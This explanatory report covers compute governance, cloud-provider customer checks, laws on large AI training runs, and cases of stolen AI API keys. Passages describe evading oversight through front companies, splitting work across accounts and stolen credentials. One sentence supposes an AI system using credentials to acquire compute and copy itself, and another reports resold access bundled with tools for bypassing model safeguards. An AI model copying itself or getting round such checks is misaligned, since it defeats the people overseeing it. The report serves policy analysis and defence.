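# Compute governance and the accountable account holder

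## How do compute rules tie computing power to a responsible person?

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power, or "compute", that AI needs. Most of this compute comes from specialised AI chips in large data centres. Governments that take this approach restrict sales of the chips, set duties for developers whose models use a great deal of compute, or ask the companies that rent out chips to identify their customers. Each measure depends on linking an amount of compute to somebody who can be held responsible for it. Many AI developers rent their chips, so the link is usually an account with a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power over the internet. The account holder is the person or company that the provider has on record as its customer.

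### Why regulators look to compute

Developers use compute mainly for training and inference. In training, a model learns from a large body of data, and a single large run can occupy thousands of linked chips for weeks. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. A popular service may use as much compute for inference as its developer uses for research and training, but each copy of the model needs relatively few chips, and the copies can run in different places.

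A training run is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second, while a run's size is the total number of FLOP it uses. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives the usual reason for regulating runs by size, which is that larger runs have produced more capable models, and greater capability brings greater risk. The risk grows partly because skills such as automated hacking can do harm as well as good, and partly because more people come to rely on the models. Lawmakers have therefore set training-run thresholds, amounts of training compute above which legal duties apply. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites the two best-known thresholds, 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 FLOP in US rules of the time.

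In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) estimated the hardware needed to perform 10^26 FLOP using the H100, then one of Nvidia's most advanced chips. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at its peak, and they assumed that a training run achieves 40% of that. A developer would then need about 48,000 H100s running continuously for 60 days, which would cost about $350 million at $5 per chip-hour. A tenth as many chips would reach the European threshold in the same time.

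The threshold is only a rough measure of a model's abilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, points out that the first phase of training once accounted for 90–99% of the total compute and was a fair guide to those abilities. Developers now also use large amounts of compute to generate synthetic data and to train models for reasoning in later phases, which the rules often exclude.

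Compute still has advantages over the other ingredients of AI, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) name four in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Large runs are detectable, because the buildings that house them need conspicuous amounts of power and cooling. Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever controls a chip can keep other people from using it. It is quantifiable, since chips can be counted and their speeds are known. And the supply chain is narrow, because TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips on machines that only ASML builds. Data and algorithms are much harder to control, because anyone can easily copy a published method. Ownership of the chips has become more concentrated since the paper appeared. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63%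 in early 2024.

Renting out chips gives a cloud provider two further means of control, because it counts the hours each customer uses and can cut the customer off at any moment. Someone who sells a chip loses control of it at the sale. Heim and Egan compared the two cases and found cloud access easier to govern on every point they compared. But in their summary they wrote that providers can keep out customers from a given country "provided sufficient end user checks".

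Know-your-customer rules, or KYC, are meant to supply those checks. The term comes from banking, where it means the duty to identify and verify a customer, and often to watch for suspicious activity afterwards. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed such a duty for the largest users of compute. The provider would add up each customer's chip-hours, which it already counts for billing, and convert them into FLOP. A customer approaching the threshold would have to supply proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and the identity of its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The provider would also ask what the compute was for and, where relevant, who was subletting it. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

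The best argument for this arrangement is that nobody rents 48,000 chips anonymously. According to Heim and Egan, in 2023 a customer who wanted more than 512 chips usually had to negotiate with the provider, and fewer than a dozen organisations trained at the scale of the US threshold. Size has become a weaker signal since then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, nearly all of it rented, so 48,000 chips would be less than 3% of what one customer uses. Epoch AI also estimated in May 2026 that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. A much larger group owns or uses the rest.

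### The chain from chip to final user

Seven parties can be involved between the purchase of a chip and the decision about what it computes. One company may fill several of these roles. Google, for example, fills most of them when it trains a model on its own chips. The table lists the record that normally exists for each role.

| Party | Role | Usual record | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | Buys the chips | Sales record | Seller and buyer |
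| Data-centre operator | Supplies building, power and cooling | Lease or hosting contract | Operator and tenant |
| Cloud provider | Rents out time on the chips | Supply contracts; log of chips and hours used | Provider |
| Account holder | Signs up and pays | Customer contract, sign-up details, invoices | Provider |
| Reseller's customer | Buys capacity from an account holder | A separate contract and invoice | Reseller |
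| Bearer of the credential | Logs in | Time, internet address and device | Provider, sometimes reseller |
| Final user | Decides what the chips compute | Often none | Nobody outside the project |

The upper part of the chain has grown longer as demand for chips has outrun what the big providers own. The newsletter article *Neoclouds*, by measuredai, describes a common arrangement. A former bitcoin miner owns the site and its power connection. A "neocloud", a younger cloud company such as CoreWeave or Nscale, leases the site for 10 to 15 years, fills it with chips, and rents the capacity to a large customer such as Microsoft or OpenAI. Microsoft, itself a cloud provider, had committed more than $60 billion to such companies by November 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Neocloud Deals Cross $60 Billion in AI Spending Frenzy* (2025). In April 2026 it agreed to take another 30,000 chips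 from Nscale at Narvik in Norway, as Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported. If Microsoft rents those chips to its own cloud customers, Nscale's customer record will list only Microsoft. The people who decide what the chips compute will appear in Microsoft's files, if at all.

Resale adds another party between the cloud provider and the user. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has access terms for US federal agencies that buy through a reseller (AWS, 2020). Under these terms, the reseller may give the agency keys to the services "via their account", meaning the reseller's. A lawful customer can therefore work for years under an account in another party's name.

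The last two rows of the table are easy to confuse. A credential is a password, key or token that lets whoever has it act as the account holder. The provider's computers check the credential and admit anyone who presents a valid one, whether an employee, a contractor, a program or a thief. For a regulator, the final user is whoever decides what the chips do, so even someone authorized to use the credential may not be the final user, such as an engineer carrying out another person's plan.

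Cloud providers know how much compute an account used far more reliably than they know who used it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) surveyed what large and small providers collect, using privacy policies and interviews. Providers hold names, billing addresses, card details, internet addresses, access times and device identifiers, much of which customers can potentially fake. They also record which hardware a customer ordered and for how many hours, and these records are very hard or impossible for the customer to alter. By design, they do not normally inspect the customer's code and data, which might reveal the real purpose. Heim and colleagues thought identity checks were feasible for the few customers at the frontier of AI if the process was rigorous enough, but they listed tying cloud accounts "to particular individuals and entities" among the problems that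 still needed work.

### The same assumption in the contract

Cloud contracts make the customer responsible for what happens under an account. Clause 2.1 of the AWS Customer Agreement, in the text dated 1 June 2026, states that "you are responsible for all activities that occur under your account". This applies whether or not the customer authorised the activity, and even if an employee, a contractor or another third party carried it out. The only exception is activity that AWS causes by breaching the agreement. AWS also states that it is not responsible for unauthorised access to the account. An older copy of the agreement in the US securities regulator's files has the same clause.

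Other terms close the remaining gaps, at least on paper. Customers may not sell or transfer their credentials or resell the services. They are responsible for their own "end users" and must suspend any who break the rules. AWS may suspend an account immediately on notice if it reasonably determines that the use could be fraudulent or a security risk. The agreement itself requires only a valid email address and form of payment to open an account.

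This is the assumption behind the policy proposals too. Behind each account there is supposed to be one party that controls what happens in it and can answer for the result. For AWS the assumption does not have to be true. The clause decides who bears the cost between two parties who agreed to it, and AWS can send the invoice without ever learning who ran the job. A regulator who wants to know who trained a model needs the fact itself, which no contract can supply. (Whether the law should also hold the customer liable for a stranger's use is a separate question.)

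### Five ways the link fails

The account holder and the final user can come apart in five ways.

- The account is taken over: a thief obtains a hospital's cloud key and runs AI jobs on the hospital's account.
- The identity is false: a customer signs up with a forged passport and papers for a company that does not exist.
- The holder is a front: a properly registered company rents chips on the instructions of a firm that could not lawfully rent them itself.
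- The capacity is passed on: a start-up rents a thousand chips and sublets half of them to another laboratory without telling the provider.
- The work is split: a developer spreads one project over accounts in several companies' names, so that each stays below the reporting threshold.

Egan and Heim foresaw most of these in 2023. They discussed shell companies, sublessors, undisclosed resale and "structuring", the banking term for splitting up a transaction to stay under a limit. They did not expect their scheme to catch everyone.

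The five cases call for different remedies. A better check of documents at sign-up may expose the forged passport, but it will not help the hospital, whose documents were genuine and whose identity the provider had right. A front company's papers may also be in order, so the provider has to ask who gives the company its instructions. Where an account holder sublets, the provider may know everything about its customer and still have no contract with the laboratory that uses the chips. Where a project is split across accounts, the provider may have accurate details for each account without knowing that they serve one project. If the accounts are with different providers, none of them can see the total alone.

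The failures can also combine. A front company can pass its computing capacity on to others, and a thief can sell access to a stolen account to somebody who has never dealt with the victim. Some similar arrangements are legal, such as when companies set up subsidiaries or authorised resellers serve government departments. An unfamiliar name in the chain is therefore a reason to ask questions, but often not a sign of wrongdoing.

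### Knowing who it is, and being able to do something about it

Even if none of the five failures occurs and a regulator can identify the responsible company, it may be unable to hold that company accountable, in the sense of making it explain itself, pay or stop. Suppose a provider in the United States checks a foreign company's registration, finds its true owners and confirms that the company's own staff are using the chips. The company then trains a model above a threshold and ignores a duty to report it. The regulator has the right name and address, but if the company has no offices, staff or assets in the United States, the regulator may be unable to collect a fine, and the company may ignore a summons. The company's home government may decline to help, or may have funded the project.

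The regulator can order the provider to close the account without knowing the customer's name. Sastry and colleagues make a similar point about intruders, who they say "can easily be expelled" once detected, and they suggest monitoring energy and compute use to detect them. Expulsion probably does end access to the chips, but it may not end access to the model. A trained model is a set of files, so a user who copies them elsewhere before the account closes loses only the use of the chips.

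The hospital is in the opposite position. A regulator can find it, question it and fine it without difficulty, and it has trained nothing.

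## Which laws and proposals rely on the account holder, and for what?

A government can find out who is training a large AI model either by making cloud providers identify and report on their customers or by making developers identify themselves. American officials and researchers have worked out the first approach in detail, but little of it has become law. The European Union and California have chosen the second, which does not depend on the account holder. Their regulators may still need a cloud provider's records to find a developer that does not identify itself.

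### Checks on the largest customers

The KYC scheme that Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 would apply to both American and foreign customers, but only to very large ones. They named no figure in FLOP, but suggested starting with the amount of compute used to train the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, which would have covered only a handful of projects. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, so they thought any company reaching the threshold could afford the paperwork. The government would review the threshold regularly with industry. It might lower the threshold as developers learned to train equally capable models with less compute, or raise it if society became better at handling the risks.

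A provider cannot always tell in advance who will reach the threshold, because customers may rent more chips as they go. Egan and Heim therefore proposed warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. They expected few customers to fall in that range, since most would be either far below the threshold or above it from the start. The scheme depends on this expectation, because a developer just above the threshold could escape notice by dividing its work between two accounts, while one far above it would need many.

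The provider would report only customers that matched a high-risk profile defined by the government, so most checks would not lead to a report. Egan and Heim's examples include organisations on the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive certain American goods. They also include companies whose owners or directors have strong ties to a country of concern, companies that cannot explain where their money comes from, and anyone asking for far more compute than the best current models need. The provider would keep a record of whom it had served or refused, and the government could order it to stop serving a customer.

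Egan and Heim's answers to evasion vary in strength. They expected a provider's ordinary fraud checks to notice a developer posing as several of its customers. If a developer spreads the work over several providers, those companies would have to share customer information, which US antitrust law may restrict. Egan and Heim suggested official guidance on the antitrust question and a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. But the method finds only matching entries, so it would miss a developer that signed up under a different company name with each provider.

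They had some hope that a new US rule, due to start in January 2024, would help against shell companies by making companies tell the government who ultimately owned them. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, removed most of that safeguard when it narrowed the rule in March 2025, and it has since made the change final. According to PPC Land's *FinCEN drops US ownership filings cutting 9bn a year in compliance costs*, the companies that still have to file give their names, addresses and tax numbers but no information about any person, and FinCEN is preparing to delete the information it already holds on individuals. A cloud provider can still ask a customer who owns it, but there will be no federal register of owners to check the answer against.

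The scheme is weakest against a stolen account, where the thief benefits from checks that the real customer passed. Egan and Heim wanted providers to watch for use that did not fit the customer's stated purpose, which might expose a training run on a hospital's account but would be less likely to expose one on an AI company's. They also considered an AI system with no legal identity that acquires compute to copy itself. Requiring proof of incorporation might stop such a system from signing up, but would not stop it from using a real customer's credentials if it already had them.

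### Four jobs for a cloud provider

A provider could do more for a regulator than identify customers. Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for providers: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

A securer protects the models and data on its machines. Cloud providers already guard their buildings, maintain the hardware and keep customers' work separate, while each customer decides which of its own people may log in and what they may do. Heim and colleagues judged this arrangement good enough against opportunistic attackers if the customer does its part, but not against state-backed hackers. They wanted stricter security standards for providers that can host the training of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. A stolen credential is a particular problem for this role because the customer was supposed to protect it.

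Record keeping mostly means retaining information the provider already collects. Governments could use the records to see how much compute different sectors use, and investigators could use them after an accident or a crime to help trace the people responsible. Heim and colleagues thought providers should usually hold the details themselves and release them only when the law required it.

Verification takes more work. The provider would confirm who the customer is and check whether a job matches the kind and size the customer declared. For the few customers at the frontier, Heim and colleagues suggested borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from finance, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's owners. A provider could do that for only a small number of customers.

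As an enforcer, the provider could withhold chips until a developer proved that it had notified the government of a large training run. The provider could also slow or shut down a suspicious job. Providers already routinely suspend accounts, but they cannot yet block a particular model because they do not normally see which model an account is running.

A mistake about the customer's identity harms record keeping and verification most, because a regulator who follows the records will identify the wrong party.

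### The 2024 identification proposal, clause by clause

The fullest attempt to turn customer checks into US law is the identification proposal *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the Commerce Department, published it in January 2024. It combined requirements from two presidential orders. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump issued on 19 January 2021, called for identity checks on foreign customers to address hackers abroad who rent American servers, carry out an attack and move on before investigators can trace them. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, added reports on large training runs and checks by foreign resellers.

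The identity checks have no compute threshold. They cover any American company that rents out computers on which customers can run their own software, even as a free trial. American resellers count as providers, but foreign subsidiaries of American providers do not. A student in Brazil who rents one small server from an American company would therefore have to prove their identity, while a laboratory renting thousands of chips from that company's subsidiary abroad might not.

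#### Foreign customers

The proposal defines a customer, or account holder, as whoever contracts with the provider to create or maintain an account. The provider must first establish whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are "U.S. persons", a term that covers citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone located in the United States. If they all are, the identity checks stop there. A front company registered in Delaware with an owner living in Ohio could pass this test even if it took instructions from abroad, unless the provider discovered who really controlled it.

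#### Data collected

A foreign customer would have to give a name, an address, the places where it would use the service, an email address, a telephone number, and the means and source of payment. The provider would also log the IP address, date and time of each visit to the account. It could verify the customer with documents or by other means, as long as it could form "a reasonable belief" about their true identity. It would keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used.

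BIS left out national identity numbers because commenters persuaded it that checking them would be too burdensome. Most of the remaining information describes the customer at sign-up. The exception is the log of visits, which can show that somebody has begun to use the account from an unfamiliar place. BIS linked the log to "ongoing verification" of who owns or controls the account, but set no standard for how closely a provider must read the log.

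#### Beneficial owners

The provider would collect the same information about anyone who owns at least 25% of a corporate customer or exercises "substantial control" over it. It would have to require customers to report new beneficial owners and recheck their details from time to time. Five partners with 20% each would fall below the ownership threshold, so the provider would have to find out which of them, if any, had substantial control. BIS asked for comments on what "substantial control" should mean.

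#### Foreign resellers

An American provider could sell through a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran an identification programme of the same standard. The provider would have to give the Commerce Department a copy of the reseller's written programme within ten days of a request, and list all its foreign resellers in a yearly filing. If the provider knew that a reseller had broken the rules and not fixed the problem, the provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

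The reseller would ordinarily keep its customers' names, so the provider would know that a checking procedure existed but not necessarily whom the reseller had checked. The clause also assumes that the provider knows which of its customers are resellers, but a start-up that sublets half its chips without telling the provider would look like any other account holder.

#### Reports of large training runs

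A provider would have to report within 15 days if it had "knowledge" of a transaction that could let a foreign person train a large AI model capable of assisting cyberattacks. BIS left the technical threshold to later rules, although Executive Order 14110 had used 10^26 operations. A foreign reseller would report to the provider, which would pass the report on. The report would name the customer and its ultimate owner and give the estimated number of operations, the dates of the training run, the type of chip, and the measures protecting the finished model from theft.

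This clause applies to more than account holders, because it covers transactions "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person". In one of BIS's examples, an American company trains a model for a foreign client on computers housed in a third company's building. The American company must report the run, even though no foreigner holds an account. "Knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials may infer it from a provider's deliberate avoidance of the facts. But if a customer deceives a provider, the provider has no such knowledge and does not have to report.

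A report would not stop the training run either. Heim and colleagues noted that the government could bar foreign customers with a record of malicious activity, but had no explicit power to make a provider halt a run because someone might misuse the model later.

#### The exemption

A provider could avoid the identity checks if the Commerce Secretary approved its programme for deterring abuse. Under the programme, the provider would look for "red flags", such as suspicious identity documents, unusual activity on an account, or a customer's warning that someone had broken in. It might respond by contacting the customer, changing the passwords, suspending the account or calling the police. The Secretary would also consider whether the provider cooperated with investigators and shared threat information with other companies, and could withdraw the exemption at any time.

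The exemption addresses stolen accounts more directly than the main rule does. A provider that followed the main rule would know its customers' names and addresses, while an exempt provider would have promised to notice when somebody else was using a customer's account. A sensible regulator would want both measures, but BIS offered the second as a substitute for the first.

Exempt providers would still have to report large training runs and name the foreign customer's ultimate owner. BIS did not explain how providers would get that name when they no longer had to collect it. A provider would probably learn a frontier customer's ultimate owner during the sales negotiation, but it might not know who owns a company on the fifth tier of a reselling chain.

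### Objections from industry and privacy law

The Commerce Department published an outline of the identity checks in September 2021, before the AI clauses existed, and received 21 comments. BIS answered them in the 2024 proposal. Some commenters thought the checks would fail because capable hackers know how to get around them. BIS recorded this objection without refuting it, and in effect replied by letting each provider design checks to suit its own risks and update them every year.

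Most commenters expected considerable costs, and several wanted an exemption for companies that already followed good security practice. Others urged BIS to allow no exemptions, arguing that they would defeat the purpose of the order. BIS accepted that compliance would cost money and offered the exemption. It estimated that 897 companies would each spend an average of 274 hours learning the rules and setting up their programmes.

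Commenters asked how the checks would fit with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and California's consumer privacy law. BIS replied that the information was either unprotected or fell within exceptions to those laws. That is a brief answer for a rule that would have thousands of foreigners sending payment details and access logs to American companies. The proposal did require providers to keep the records from outsiders and from employees who didn't need them.

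Commenters also warned that foreign customers would move to providers in other countries because of a separate power to restrict accounts from whole countries, or from particular persons, linked to malicious cyber activity. BIS responded that the Secretary would have to weigh the competitive harm to American providers before using that power.

The full proposal did not satisfy the critics. In April 2024 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American servers but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* that the measures had "multiple deficiencies" that would make them ineffective. Heim and colleagues cited similar criticism from a federal advisory committee on telecommunications, but did not defend the broad identity rule. They limited their own proposals to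 frontier AI, where the burden would fall on a few large companies and individuals' privacy would be less of a concern.

The objection about effectiveness is the strongest of these when applied to hackers who need one cheap server for an afternoon. It is weaker for anyone who needs thousands of linked chips for months, because the provider has more time and more reason to investigate. In 2023, Egan and Heim had suggested a compromise of light checks for everyone and thorough ones above a high threshold. BIS wrote the light checks for foreigners and a duty to report large runs, but did not require deeper investigation of the customers behind those runs.

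### What remained after January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. This removed the instructions behind the proposal's reports on large training runs and its duties for foreign resellers. Executive Order 13984, from Trump's first term, stayed in force, so the Commerce Department kept its authority to require identity checks on foreign customers and to grant exemptions from them. That order also mentions sub-lessees, which might give the department another way to reach a reseller's customers, though BIS had based the foreign reseller clause on the revoked order.

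The proposal seems never to have become law. The comment period BIS announced ended on 29 April 2024. FR Tracker, an automated index of federal rules, shows no final rule matching *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). This is modest evidence, because the entry is undated and such an index can miss a match. In November 2026, the department instead used export controls to address remote access to chips. The interim final rule that BIS (2026) announced requires licences for chips in data centres that supply "significant" compute to companies based in China and other restricted countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

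If the department finalised the 2024 proposal today under the older order alone, a provider with an approved programme would not have to check customers' identities or report large training runs. The original design exempted such a provider from the identity checks but still required the reports. The largest providers are best placed to earn approval.

### Laws that look to the developer

The EU's AI Act puts the duty on the model's developer, which it calls the "provider", and not on the cloud company. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August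 2025, and the Act lets the Commission fine developers from 2 August 2026.

Two features of the Act help with problems that customer checks don't solve. A company that has a model developed for it and markets the model under its own name counts as the developer, even if a contractor rents the chips. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, so regulators have someone to contact. But these duties apply only if the model reaches the European market, so a company that trains a model in secret and keeps it for its own use elsewhere may have no obligations to the Commission.

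California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who trains, or starts training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish safety information when they release such a model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law does not require developers to announce every training run that crosses the threshold.

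Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

These laws apply to developers regardless of whose account they use. Someone who trains a model on stolen compute has the same duties as someone who rents it openly, and splitting the work among six cloud providers does not change the total compute used. The weakness is that the regulator relies on developers to identify themselves. That is reasonable for a famous company with a product to sell and a reputation to protect, but a thief or a front company will not come forward. None of the three laws gives cloud providers a general duty to report who is using their chips for a large run.

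An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have imposed such a duty on operators of computing clusters, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill defined a cluster as linked machines able to perform at least 10^20 operations per second, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. Executive Order 14110 had used the same figures to define which clusters owners had to report to the federal government. Whenever a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, business purpose and means of payment, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to log every visit to the account, keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's work promptly.

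The clause would have applied to both Californian and foreign customers, and would have let the state's attorney general check what a developer said about itself against a cloud company's records. Like Egan and Heim's scheme, it would have started with the party that signed the contract. It had no separate requirement to identify the customer's beneficial owners. SB 53, the second frontier AI bill to reach Newsom, did not include the cluster clause.

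The table compares these laws and proposals by the failures each would probably miss, even if every cloud provider obeyed the rules. "Resale" here means subletting the provider does not know about.

| Instrument | Who must know or report | Trigger | Status in late 2026 | Failures it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme | Cloud provider | Compute at the level of 2023's leading models | Research proposal | Takeover of a checked account; well-hidden fronts and resale; splitting under unrelated names |
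| 2024 proposal: identity checks | US provider; foreign resellers for their own customers | Any account with a foreign customer or beneficial owner | Apparently never final; order behind the reseller duties revoked | Takeover; fronts with American owners on paper; resale; links between split accounts |
| 2024 proposal: training reports | US provider, with reports from foreign resellers | Knowledge of a large run for a foreign person | Apparently never final; underlying order revoked | Any of the five, if the provider is deceived |
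| EU AI Act | Developer | More than 10^25 FLOP, for models on the EU market | In force | Any of the five, if the developer stays silent |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | In force | Any of the five, if the developer stays silent |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer | Close to SB 53 | Signed; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Any of the five, if the developer stays silent |
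| SB 1047's cluster clause | Cluster operator | Customer uses enough compute to train a covered model | Vetoed in 2024 | Takeover; fronts; resale; splitting below the trigger |
| 2026 remote access rule | Parties supplying or using controlled chips in data centres | "Significant" compute for companies based in restricted countries | In force since 19 November 2026 | Cases in which nobody in the supply chain learns of the restricted company |

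## How often are cloud accounts hijacked, and what does a thief obtain?

Customer checks cannot prevent an account takeover, because the thief uses an account that a genuine customer opened. If somebody stole a hospital's cloud key, rechecking the provider's file on the hospital would only confirm that the hospital exists. If a regulator asked which customer used the compute, the provider would give the hospital's name.

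Thorough customer checks may make an account more attractive to thieves. A provider is more likely to offer a vetted customer extra chips or access to models that aren't public, and whoever steals the credentials gets the same privileges.

It is hard to say how often cloud accounts are hijacked. Most published figures come from security companies, which either count attacks on decoy systems or describe the victims who called them in. Neither method can measure the share of all cloud accounts that are hijacked, and the companies usually sell protection against the attacks they describe. Reports from the victims themselves are rarer but often more informative.

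### From the first report to a black market

Most of the recent evidence concerns LLMjacking, the unauthorised use of a victim's paid access to AI models, usually through stolen credentials. LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Businesses pay for these models by the token, a short chunk of text. Their programs attach an API key, a long string of characters, to each request so that the AI company knows whom to bill. In *LLMjacking*, David (2026) compares the key to a credit card number, since anyone who has it can spend the owner's money.

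The security company Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" in May 2024. Brucato (2024), in *LLMjacking*, described thieves who had taken cloud credentials from a web server with a known flaw. They were checking what each credential could do on ten AI services, but were not yet asking the models real questions. Brucato also found signs of software that pools many accounts behind one address, which suggested that the thieves meant to sell access.

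His report is the source of an estimate that security companies still repeat, a loss of more than $46,000 a day, though nobody had received such a bill. Brucato based it on AWS's standard quota for the model Claude 2, which let a customer process up to 500,000 tokens a minute. At an average list price of $0.016 per thousand tokens, that costs $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day. A thief who continuously used the full quota in four of AWS's regions would therefore cost the victim $46,080 a day. Sysdig's later figure of more than $100,000 a day is also an estimate, for the more expensive Claude 3 Opus. Red Sky Alliance's *LLMjacking*, a repost of an investigation by the security company Fortinet, accurately describes both numbers as the victim's "exposure".

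By September 2024, Sysdig had recorded prompts that thieves sent to AI models through hijacked accounts. About 95% were for role-play, much of it sexual, according to Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024). One user appeared to be a student at a Russian university who wanted help with a chatbot project at a time when Amazon had restricted its services in Russia. The company could read prompts only from thieves who had not checked whether the account was recording them, so the sample omits the careful ones. Sysdig also reported a tenfold rise in requests during July 2024, but it was watching a small part of the market, where one busy customer could account for much of the traffic.

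In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, and in February 2025 it named four of them, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It accused members of the group, which it calls Storm-2139, of collecting customers' credentials that had leaked onto public websites, using them to reach Microsoft's AI services, and reselling the access with tools for bypassing the safeguards. Buyers used the access to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. A large provider can evidently trace some of the people behind a stolen account, but Microsoft needed its own investigators and a lawsuit to do so, because its customer records listed the victims.

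The market became more organised over the following year. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) describe a campaign that they and colleagues at Pillar Security observed in December 2025 and January 2026. Automated scanners searched the internet for AI systems that anyone could use without a password, other machines tested the systems found, and a website sold access to more than 30 AI providers at 40–60% below the normal price. Pillar watched the campaign through honeypots, decoy systems set up to attract attackers, so its widely quoted total of 35,000 attack sessions counts attacks on the decoys rather than victims. By late January, 60% of the attack traffic came from a separate campaign with other aims. In *LLMjacking*, Morin (2026) treats the operation as proof that Sysdig's prediction of a black market had come true. That seems right, although the operation mainly targeted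 unprotected servers, which a thief can use without hijacking anyone's account.

### The cases of 2026

The fullest account from a victim comes from METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal server protected by a login page that AI had helped to write. A flaw in the page left the server open to the internet for several days. An intruder found it, asked one of the agents for its API key, and used the key for three weeks.

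METR gives several reasons why nobody noticed. Its staff often run large tests and were accustomed to heavy use and odd error messages, and the internal dashboard did not show everyone the requests the AI company had rejected for exceeding its limits. The AI company had also given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to alarm anyone.

A small company in Mexico found out faster because it received a bill. Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, reports that somebody used the three developers' key for Google's AI models heavily for about two days in February. The article relies on a Reddit post by one of the developers. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) adds that they had asked Google to reduce the charge but had not received a reduction by early March.

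In October, a thief obtained many companies' keys at once by breaking into Railway, which hosts software for other businesses. Railway's customers store passwords and keys in its system so that their programs can use them. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* attributes the break-in to a previously unknown flaw in the software that prepares customers' programs to run. The customers may have guarded their own accounts well, and the AI companies received valid keys. According to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*, OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many AI models, declined to refund the use of stolen keys.

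The broadest evidence is in Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published in November, which draws on cases that its incident-response business, Mandiant, handled during the year. The victims included banks, retailers, and technology and transport companies in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reported that in several cases the thieves, not the victim, had switched on the AI services that produced the bill. One reseller offered subscribers unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, and a victim paid almost $1 million for what those subscribers used.

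The security company Palo Alto Networks has handled similar cases involving relay services, which it calls "transfer stations". These services pass customers' requests to AI companies through accounts held in other names. In some cases, a relay service was using stolen credentials within minutes of their exposure.

| Case | Source of the evidence | Scale | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use watched by Sysdig, mid-2024 | Monitoring of stolen access | Over 85,000 requests | No bill reported | 61,000 of the requests came in three hours |
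| Operation Bizarre Bazaar, winter 2025–26 | Decoys run by Pillar Security | 35,000 attack sessions, about 972 a day | Not measured | Attacks began within hours of a system appearing in public scans |
| Mexican developers, February 2026 | Victim's post | One company | About $82,000, against a usual $180 a month | About two days |
| METR, March 2026 | Victim's investigation | One key | About $600,000 in free credits | Three weeks |
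| Google's cases, 2026 | Incident response | Several victims, total not given | Over $100,000 in a day; up to $1 million in all | Over 500,000 requests in under eight hours in one case |
| Railway, October 2026 | Host's investigation | Keys and settings from up to about 100,000 workspaces | About $740,000 | Railway noticed the intruder after six and a half hours |

These losses should not be added together, because the same case may appear more than once. Google and Palo Alto Networks both mention a bill of about $1 million, and Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) repeats a similar one without naming the victim. The companies also have reason to publicise their worst cases. Okta's article includes an architect who received an unauthorised bill for $25,000, and smaller thefts may never reach a newspaper.

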